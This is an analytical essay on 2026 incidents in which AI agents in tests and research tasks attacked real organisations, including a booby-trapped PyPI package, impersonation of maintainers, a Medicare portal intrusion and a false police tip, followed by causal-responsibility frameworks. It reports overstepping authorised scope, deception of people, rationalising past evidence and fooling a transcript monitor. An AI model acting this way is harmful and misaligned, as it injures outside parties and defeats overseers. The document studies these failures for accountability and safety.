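The agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions from OpenAI to use one assigned vulnerability, and many of them knew they were going beyond it. Anthropic's instructions set no such limit for the Claude models that broke into other organisations during its hacking tests, and Anthropic had given those models a false description of where they were.

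Anthropic started checking its tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI made its own incident public. It went through 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, counts these as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same target.

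Each model had to break into a machine and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, and did not limit where it could look for the flag. But the machines were online, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed for months. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched off its classifiers for the test.

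In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident. It had happened in January and appeared in transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed. By then Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it attacked | What it made of signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine, after accidentally cutting off its own target | Treated the machine as part of the exercise, apart from a brief doubt |
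| Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as its fictional target; it downloaded user records and deleted an account | Recognised a real company, assumed it belonged to the exercise and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Anyone who installed a booby-trapped package that it published on PyPI, the public registry for Python software; 15 systems did | Noticed that this might be the real internet, then decided it was simulated |
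| Internal research model | One company's systems, after its own target shut down and it had scanned roughly 9,000 others | Tested the question, concluded it was in a replica, later recognised a real company and stopped |

### A false belief that the operator supplied

In July Anthropic described these incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed Anthropic's statement that the systems were simulated.

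At the start of each run, this is a good excuse. The exercise is meant to involve attacking a practice network, and if the prompt had been true, the attack would have affected nobody outside that network. Designers also deliberately make practice networks look realistic, so a realistic target is little evidence that the network is real. Shah and colleagues would call the result a mistake, in this case one caused by the operator.

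The excuse gets weaker as evidence against the belief builds up. A demolition crew that has been assured a building is empty is not to blame for thinking so, but if it hears voices inside, it has to stop and look, even if it isn't sure anyone is there. Carrying on could kill someone, while stopping would delay the work by an afternoon. A model in a hacking test is in a similar position, since Anthropic loses one test result if the model abandons the exercise.

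Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real PyPI would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the system clock as proof of staging. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money and cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider. After it published the package, a security company's scanner installed it and leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

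The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the model "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion". The office also pressed the company for evidence beyond the transcripts. This was sensible, because a transcript in which the model keeps writing "simulation" cannot show whether its belief that it was in one caused the attack.

### Changing the evidence to see what the models would do

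The September assessment contains evidence of that kind. Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real, giving it reasons to think otherwise should have made it attack less.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. It abandoned that route altogether only when an explicit line stated that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 percent of re-runs. Its response to certainty counts in its favour, but it needed very little certainty that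 the target was simulated to continue.

Its answers to questions followed the same pattern. It once estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers pressed it like this, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back 7 percent of the time.

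Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1 percent that the model had clearly labelled as real during the incident. This gap overstates the bias, because the fresh copies hadn't read the prompt's statement that the whole environment was simulated, and anyone who trusts such a statement should discount lifelike details. But trust in the prompt doesn't explain why Mythos 5 never ran a systematic check like the one the internal research model ran.

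Part of the problem may be a weakness in long sessions, much like the one that complicated the Replit case. When the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more steps since. A model that forgets a limit that quickly has trouble stopping what it has started, which is not quite the same as not caring about the limit. Anthropic inspected the model's internal activity and found hints of unspoken doubt about the simulation, but it calls those results inconclusive.

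Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. It knew the company was real but thought it had permission. In re-runs it acted against the company's site about 69 percent of the time, and adding a record that showed the business had existed for years changed almost nothing. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than tampering. A note from the operator cut it to zero. Nobody had told Opus 4.7 that this company had agreed to take part. The model inferred it from the shared name and from being able to reach the site, and the prompt did not rule this out because it did not specify the scope. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model conceded every time that nobody had. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which fits because the model would have exposed the assumption if it had asked itself the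 same question.

The internal research model looked best in the July account because it stopped without prompting. Anthropic took some "cautious optimism" from this because the model was its most recent. But the model backed off within ten steps of recognising a real company in only 5.5 percent of re-runs, so the original run may have been lucky. When the researchers added an instruction saying it could end a broken task without penalty, however, it quit in every re-run soon after finding that its target was gone.

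After the early Opus 4.6 broke its target, it tried on its own to abort the exercise, but the command failed because Anthropic's software was misconfigured. It tried seven more times during the run. It went on to take over somebody else's machine and read a person's private information, without ever questioning whether it was allowed to. Even so, the set-up contributed more here than in any of the other three incidents, since a working abort command would probably have ended the run before anyone outside was affected.

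By September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude wrote. It now says the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, but still holds that the models never pursued goals beyond the task. The revised account is more credible than the original, partly because it rests on experiments and partly because it is less favourable to the company. However, Anthropic relied on other AI models to grade most of the answers, and it has not studied the January incident in the same depth. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

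The retraction also affects how much weight a chain of thought deserves as evidence. Agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that they were out of bounds, and they had nothing to gain by inventing that. A stated belief deserves more suspicion when it excuses the agent's next step. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claims about being in a simulation. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

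The people who ran the tests still bear some responsibility. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic tells test partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description is false, the model has to work out what follows, and Mythos 5 concluded that the internet must be fake. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies if the model finds that it has access. Partners must also check that every task can be solved and watch runs as they happen.

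All four incidents took place in tests that Irregular had built, with the same open connection and the same kind of prompt, so they are not four independent samples of Claude's conduct. Developers also share testing contractors. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers hacking tests of an OpenAI model, and a mistake in one contractor's environments could expose outsiders to models from several companies at once.

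### The UK institute leaves the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations or otherwise outside the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents the same day.

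The worst sequence came from Mythos 5. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, it searched the open internet for words related to its task and found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project containing malicious code. To get the change approved, it researched the maintainers, wrote to them under invented names and used a second account to endorse its own work. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had the second account vouch for it. A maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

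Nobody had been watching the test. AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

In some runs, a faulty prompt from AISI also gave the agent a false belief, in this case that the task had no solution within the rules. OpenAI's agents had concluded much the same about their tasks. But AISI adds that the agent behaved the same way in other runs, when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also had not told its agents to leave real people alone, explaining that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

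It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 knew it was deceiving a real person, and AISI describes its findings so far as mixed. The deception alone does not settle the question, because tricking a fictional employee would be legitimate in a practice attack. The agent's reaction to the public warning is harder to explain that way. When a stranger with no visible part in the exercise told others not to install the code, the agent planned when its second account should reply so that the account would look independent.

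Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls conduct like this "genie behavior". The term is a useful name for what these tests have in common, an agent delivering what someone asked for by means that nobody would have accepted. It leaves open whether the fault lies with the agent or the request. AISI went further in October by putting "alignment failures" in the title of its follow-up on why Mythos 5 had acted this way.

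### What a comparison between models can show

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and no classifiers had attacked real targets. If he is right, the set-up explains the incident and the model hardly matters. AISI's test allows a check that a single incident cannot, because seven models faced the same kind of task with the same freedom. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, and the other five models took none, although they had the same open connection.

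An investigator looking at a single incident sees one model in one set-up and has to guess what another model would have done. If different models behave differently in the same set-up, the difference is evidence about the models. Very few cases in this field allow that comparison.

The raw count of 17 actions to 2 exaggerates the contrast, though, because most of the 17 belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Counting runs is fairer. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). If the two models were equally prone to acting out of bounds, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifty. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files, which later agents found and used. An early transgression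 could therefore have made later ones more likely.

The five models with no incidents shared the remaining 44 runs, about nine each on average. A model as prone to incidents as Mythos 5 would have none in nine runs about one time in eight. Together, the 44 runs make it very unlikely that these models generally behave like Mythos 5, but they cannot show that any of them is less prone to incidents than GPT-5.6 Sol.

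The actions also differ in how serious they were. In one, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held code for attacking a program on the practice network. The attack never worked, and there is no evidence that anyone outside connected to the server. AISI counted the action as unsanctioned because it involved real outside services and the task did not require it. The tally counts it the same as impersonating people to get malware approved.

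Differences in ability complicate the comparison more. A weak model may leave real people alone only because it never gets far enough to consider involving them, in which case its clean record isn't evidence of restraint. Weakness doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low rate, since it was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack and so is plainly capable of going out of bounds. Its part in that attack also shows that a low rate in one setting guarantees little about another. The faulty prompts could also have distorted the comparison if they fell mostly on Mythos 5's runs. Even with classifiers switched off, the two companies' models differ in their other safeguards, since each has had its own safety training.

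Anthropic's later simulations address some of these objections. Anthropic gave eight Claude models a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving someone, in 82 percent of its runs. The other models did so in 12 to 39 percent of theirs. The rate was 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as its most capable model in the comparison, so greater capability cannot fully explain Mythos 5's higher rate.

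These percentages are poor estimates of what would happen outside a test. The AI system that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Every model that did serious harm had said that its surroundings or the people in them were fake, which was true this time. Anthropic was also comparing its own products, and the newer ones did better.

The ranking also depends on the situation. When researchers replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, the newer Opus 5 declined every time to continue. When they replayed the point at which the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined. A model's tendency to act harmfully varies with the situation, so a comparison measures the model's contribution only under the conditions tested.

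Comparing versions of one model shows most clearly where the tendency to carry out such attacks comes from. Anthropic built a simplified test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks where it could cheat did so in 38 percent of runs.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some tasks that researchers had made impossible, in which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The second version's training omitted these tasks and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company has found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now considers omitting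 the impossible tasks a mistake that probably contributed. When it gave a half-trained copy of the model more of these tasks, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

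## An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all told the agents in their hacking tests to break into something. In June 2026 OpenAI instead asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent searched government websites for the answer and ended up running its own commands on a server belonging to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. No user wanted harm and nobody had asked for an attack, so the classification depends largely on what the agent had permission to do.

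### What the agent reached

The break-in happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents a minister released to parliament in November. The agent then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures.

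OpenAI later described the method in an email to Services Australia. The agent found it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

The portal is separate from the systems that handle individual Medicare claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. OpenAI's statements about credentials conflict. The 10 September email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed any, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. But OpenAI's public account at the end of the month listed credentials among what the agent had accessed, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

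The two sides also describe the start of the break-in differently. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced it on 24 September, said that blocks had clearly been telling the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the model had difficulty obtaining the information and then took unauthorised actions. An agent can infer what the owner wants from a reply that access is forbidden, but not from a time-out or an empty table. The government has not published its review of the incident, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of reply the agent received.

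### The delay and the inquiry

OpenAI did not notice the break-in when it happened. It found the record by 12 August, while searching billions of old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It wrote to the agency's address for members of the public to report security flaws. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

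Albanese told Sam Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to attend. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the break-in was "not super-sophisticated" and OpenAI's response had not been good enough. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also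 agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

Kwon gave two reasons for the delay and the choice of inbox. OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and its staff wrote to their technical counterparts because they had been "thinking about this as a technical situation", as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The second reason shows that how people classify an incident affects how they respond to it. OpenAI's email opened by notifying the agency of a security vulnerability, as an outside researcher would when reporting a flaw in somebody else's server. If OpenAI's staff had treated the event mainly as misconduct by their own model, they would have had more reason to call a minister.

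Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests and will notify victims before it has all the facts. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government sites. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

The government moved towards a reporting requirement on 10 November, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting that would include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Under that wording, a company would not have to decide which of the two it was dealing with before it reported. Albanese also promised a regulator able to impose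 significant penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### Whose permission counts

An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems it is permitted to use and actions it is permitted to take. The operator's permission is enough on the operator's own computers, but on anyone else's the agent also needs the owner's permission. OpenAI could have ordered its agent to stay away from the Medicare portal, but it could not authorise the agent to run commands there.

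News reports describe the agent's task but do not quote the prompt, which may have contained no limits. Even so, someone who asks an assistant to look up a spending figure expects it to use published sources, or perhaps to write to the agency. Users of coding agents leave similar conditions unstated, but a condition such as keeping a service running during a repair protects the user, who can at least be blamed for leaving it out. The condition missing here protected Services Australia, which had no say in the prompt, so OpenAI's silence could not count as the agency's consent.

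A research agent has to get past obstacles such as broken links, awkwardly formatted tables, and figures buried several menus deep in old websites. It would be useless if it gave up at the first difficulty, but an agent that tried to overcome every obstacle would be dangerous. Anews and TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* describe several kinds of obstacle that OpenAI's models met on Australian sites.

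| Government body | What OpenAI's models did |
|---|---|
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Accessed its public crime-mapping tool |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key for a health reporting system and retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey figures |
| New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service | Sent specially written queries to a fire-history service and inferred details of its database that were not meant to be public |
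| Services Australia | Ran commands on the server of the Medicare statistics portal |

Anyone may open a public map, although OpenAI has said that its models used the government sites in unauthorised ways. The exposed key is harder to judge. Somebody had left it where an agent could find it, but leaving a key exposed does not give others permission to use it. The fire-history service returned results for the queries it received.

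What an agent is authorised to do has to depend on what the owner meant to permit. If it depended on what the software allows, even the Medicare agent would have stayed within its scope, because every break-in through a flaw uses something the software allows. An agent can only infer what the owner meant, and a password prompt or a refusal is good evidence of a limit. In the Medicare case, the method itself was evidence of a limit, whatever replies the server had sent before, because nobody builds a page for looking up statistics so that strangers can run commands on the server behind it.

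Outsiders can get this wrong too. On the day of the announcement, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with the three other sites known at the time appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. A few days later, OpenAI's account contradicted him, at least about the exposed key.

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence for a person to intentionally access restricted data knowing that the access is unauthorised. An agent is not a person in law, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in at the time. Access can therefore be unauthorised without anyone having committed this offence.

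HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court or prosecutor has decided the question. The article also says the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

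The review suggested an offence that would apply to a company if its model behaved harmfully and it had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop it, without requiring proof that the company knew about the harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposal is still only an option for officials to explore, and Albanese did not say whether the June incident would have breached the new laws.

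### Wrong aims, poor judgement or missing restrictions

A model's unintended actions count as misalignment, even if it has no goal of its own, unless lack of ability explains them. Nothing made public suggests that this agent was pursuing anything except the spending figure, but it showed more ability than its task required. Kwon called the breaches accidental, while OpenAI's spokesperson referred to a review of "misaligned model activity". Both descriptions can be true, because Kwon's is about what the company intended and the spokesperson's is about what the model did.

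Shah and colleagues' stricter definition requires that the model knew it was causing harm. The Hugging Face agents wrote down that they were out of bounds, but the published accounts of the Medicare break-in describe only what the agent did, not what it was thinking. The test file could not have contained any spending figures, and people who have found a way to run commands on a server often create such a file to check that the method works. The agent therefore probably understood that it was controlling the server. It is less certain that it also understood the owner would object, but it had already tried to reach another agency's non-public data that morning, so a single misread error message is an unlikely explanation.

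Poor judgement is the best-supported explanation. If the agent had stopped, the worst result would have been an unanswered question about skin medicines, and it accepted a serious intrusion to avoid that. "Recklessness", Anthropic's word for what Opus 4.7 did, fits here as well. OpenAI could test this by replaying the run with an explicit notice that the portal's owner forbids such access. Stopping would mean the agent had misjudged its permission in the original run. If it carried on, it would be putting its task above a prohibition it knew about, which would come much closer to showing wrong aims.

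The break-in was possible because the internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Nobody was watching the agent closely enough to notice what it was doing. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. The portal was an old system with a serious flaw, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. Kwon's advice that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites was sensible, though awkward coming from the company whose agent had broken in.

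Restrictions can only partly prevent such attacks, because an agent that researches public spending needs to reach government websites. Cutting off its internet access would have prevented the attack, but also the research. A monitor that inspects what the agent sends could distinguish a search from a command, but it too would need information about what the site's owner allows.

The Medicare agent was not an isolated case. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. That total covers more than research tasks, and it could still be a very low rate over billions of runs. But when a company runs that many agents, even a low rate can affect many website owners.

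### Scope as a condition of release

OpenAI now tests for this behaviour before it releases a model. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the public after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Holding back a product costs money, so the decision is better evidence of concern than an apology. It also suggests that the problem was not limited to the experimental models of June. Without the test results, however, outsiders cannot tell how often the model went out of scope or how much harm it could have done.

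Such a test needs a boundary defined in advance. On the open web, an agent finds sites and forms its operator never considered, and even a careful list of prohibitions can omit the relevant one. Anthropic learned this with a much weaker model.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

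Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the company's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

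The model stayed within its scope if judged by access alone, because the police had opened the form to everyone and Anthropic had not forbidden its use. But the police had not invited people to submit made-up evidence. Most people would also read the ban on destructive submissions as covering a false lead in a murder case, and the model could have read it that way too.

The task itself encouraged the tip, because the model had to make up something to do on whatever page it received, and the obvious thing to do on a page that asks for tips is to send one. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank, even though its message asked for a reply. That looks more like a model completing a sample form than one trying to mislead detectives. It may not have understood that real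 investigators would read the tip, which would make sending it a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense.

Anthropic counted the tip among several actions outside its models' intended scope. It said these actions had done little harm, but warned that the same behaviour could do far more damage in stronger models. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It could also have run the exercise on copies of the pages, where a submitted form would not have reached anyone.

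## What the cases share, and whether causal tests can sort them

The false tip to the Philadelphia police resulted from an odd task, a model that invented a witness, and a test that ran on live pages. Most of the other incidents also had several causes. In the comparison below, "strong" means a factor played a large part in the harm, according to the published evidence, and "weak" means it played a small part. "Unknown" means the deciding facts are private or disputed. The intent column covers only a user's wish to harm someone else.

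| Case | User's intent to harm | Instructions | Model's choices | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's blog post | Unknown | Strong | Unknown | Strong |
| Replit deletion | Absent | Absent | Strong | Strong |
| OpenClaw inbox | Absent | Weak | Unknown | Strong |
| Amazon outage | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Strong |
| GTG-1002 hacking campaign | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Adam Raine and ChatGPT | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
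| Grok images | Strong | Strong | Absent | Strong |
| Hugging Face break-in | Absent | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Anthropic's test break-ins | Absent | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| AISI's test runs | Absent | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Medicare portal | Absent | Unknown | Strong | Strong |
| Philadelphia tip | Absent | Strong | Weak | Strong |

The Raine row is mostly unknown because OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and no court has yet decided the question. In the Rathbun row, the two unknowns depend on each other. If the operator ordered the post, intent is strong and the model's part is smaller.

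Deployment is a strong contributor in ten of the twelve rows, which is unsurprising because an agent can damage only what somebody has connected it to. An investigator will therefore nearly always find a decision about access behind the harm. That decision may be the best thing to fix, but deployment contributes to almost every case, so it can't help distinguish one kind from another.

The incidents aren't a fair sample of AI harm. Five of the rows come from tests and experiments by developers or a government institute, and ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot rarely starts an argument about classification. Intent to harm is therefore probably more common in general than in this table, where it has two strong marks out of twelve.

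Some cases lean clearly one way. GTG-1002 was misuse, however gullible Claude was. The Grok images were misuse by the users who wanted to humiliate someone, although xAI's decisions contributed heavily to the harm. The Hugging Face break-in was misalignment. Replit's row has almost the same marks, but the deletion is much less certain to be misalignment because there is far less evidence of what Replit's agent understood. The Philadelphia tip and the first deletions in Yue's inbox look most like mistakes.

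That leaves several cases unsorted. A causal test could help if it identified which contribution produced the harm, without anyone having to judge how large each contribution was.

### The but-for test

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) describe the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, the law of civil claims for injury.

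The Replit deletion had several but-for causes. The records would have survived if the agent had asked before running its command, if Replit had kept test and live data apart, or if Lemkin had never tried the product. In a nineteenth-century passage that Halpern and Hitchcock quote, John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions, and that nobody has a philosophical right to call one of them alone the cause.

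Sometimes the test identifies no cause. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. Removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so neither counts as a cause. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both the lightning and the match, each counts as a cause.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting an investigator alter the surrounding circumstances. On their definition, a factor is an actual cause if it and the harm both occurred, and if the harm would have depended on it with certain other factors changed or held fixed. The match is a cause of the fire because, without the lightning, the fire would have depended on it.

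The definition has to limit which alterations count, or it would count too many things as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the limit with an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup stands ready to do it if she fails. The death doesn't depend on the assassin in the simple sense, because the backup would have stepped in. The repaired definition still identifies her, rather than the backup, as a cause because the victim drank her poison.

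OpenAI's agents had backups of this kind. After the company blocked the flaw the agents had used in June, they escaped through a different one in July. Patching any one flaw might only have changed their route, so by the simple test, the flaw they used might not count as a cause of the break-in.

### Scoring the causes

A factor either is an actual cause or it isn't. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0.

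Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of those six votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each voter in the majority scores 1. If the winner gets all eleven, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

A simplified model of the Hugging Face break-in shows what the score can do for an AI incident. Suppose the harm needed an impossible task, training that had rewarded cheating, a network path to the outside, and a failure to stop the tests. Give each factor the value 1 if it was present and 0 if it was not:

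harm = min(task, reward, path, failure to stop)

The minimum is 1 only if all four are 1. Changing any one to 0 prevents the harm without any other change, so each has a k of 0 and a score of 1.

Now suppose there were two network paths and either was enough:

harm = min(task, reward, max(path A, path B), failure to stop)

Closing path A alone does not change the outcome, because path B remains open. Path A becomes decisive only once path B is closed, which is one other change, so k is 1 and path A's score is 1/2. The same holds for path B.

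| Factor | All four factors needed | Either of two paths enough |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | 1 | 1 |
| Rewarded cheating | 1 | 1 |
| Network path A | 1 | 1/2 |
| Network path B | Not in the model | 1/2 |
| Failure to stop | 1 | 1 |

Neither version picks out one cause. The scores measure how close each factor came to being decisive by itself. They aren't shares of the blame, since they add up to 4 in both columns for a single break-in. Even with two paths, the model's training and the company's failure to stop the tests get equal scores, so the scores don't separate the two factors that someone choosing between misalignment and careless deployment would want to tell apart.

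The score does capture part of what people mean by responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports experiments on responsibility within groups in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual test.

The measure is awkward for network security, however, because the more holes a network has, the lower each one scores. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), which applies the measure to robot failures, gives a cause with ten backups a score of 1/11. By the same arithmetic, each of eleven holes in a company's network would score 1/11, while the only hole in a better network would score 1. An investigator can avoid this result by treating "the company left its network open" as one factor, which again scores 1.

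That freedom is a general feature of the method. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, says that something is a cause only relative to a chosen model of events, and that there is not necessarily a right model. A model of a patient's lung cancer that has no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking was the cause. Likewise, an account of the Hugging Face attack that lists only the tasks and the agents' behaviour cannot show that the shared server mattered. Halpern regards this as an advantage because the argument is then about whether the model represents the world well. It does help in one respect, because writing the model down shows what was left out.

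Timing can also change the scores. The scores of 1/2 assume that agents used both paths at once. If they used path A while path B was open but unused, path B was not a cause and scores 0. Path A then scores 1 if the investigator may consider a case where agents ignore an open path B, and 1/2 if that case is too unrealistic. Chockler and Halpern find the same two possible scores for the first thrower when two people throw rocks at a bottle and the second rock would have hit it if the first had not.

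Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intent, which is a more basic limitation. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the hackers' orders and Claude's compliance were probably both necessary for the intrusions to happen as they did, so each would score 1. In the Hugging Face model, rewarded cheating also scores 1. A deliberate crime, a deceived model and an unintended effect of training therefore all get the same score. Misuse is defined by what a person intended, so a score that ignores intent cannot identify it.

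A separate measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what a person knew. It is the responsibility their action would carry, averaged over the situations they thought possible. Chockler and Halpern give the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

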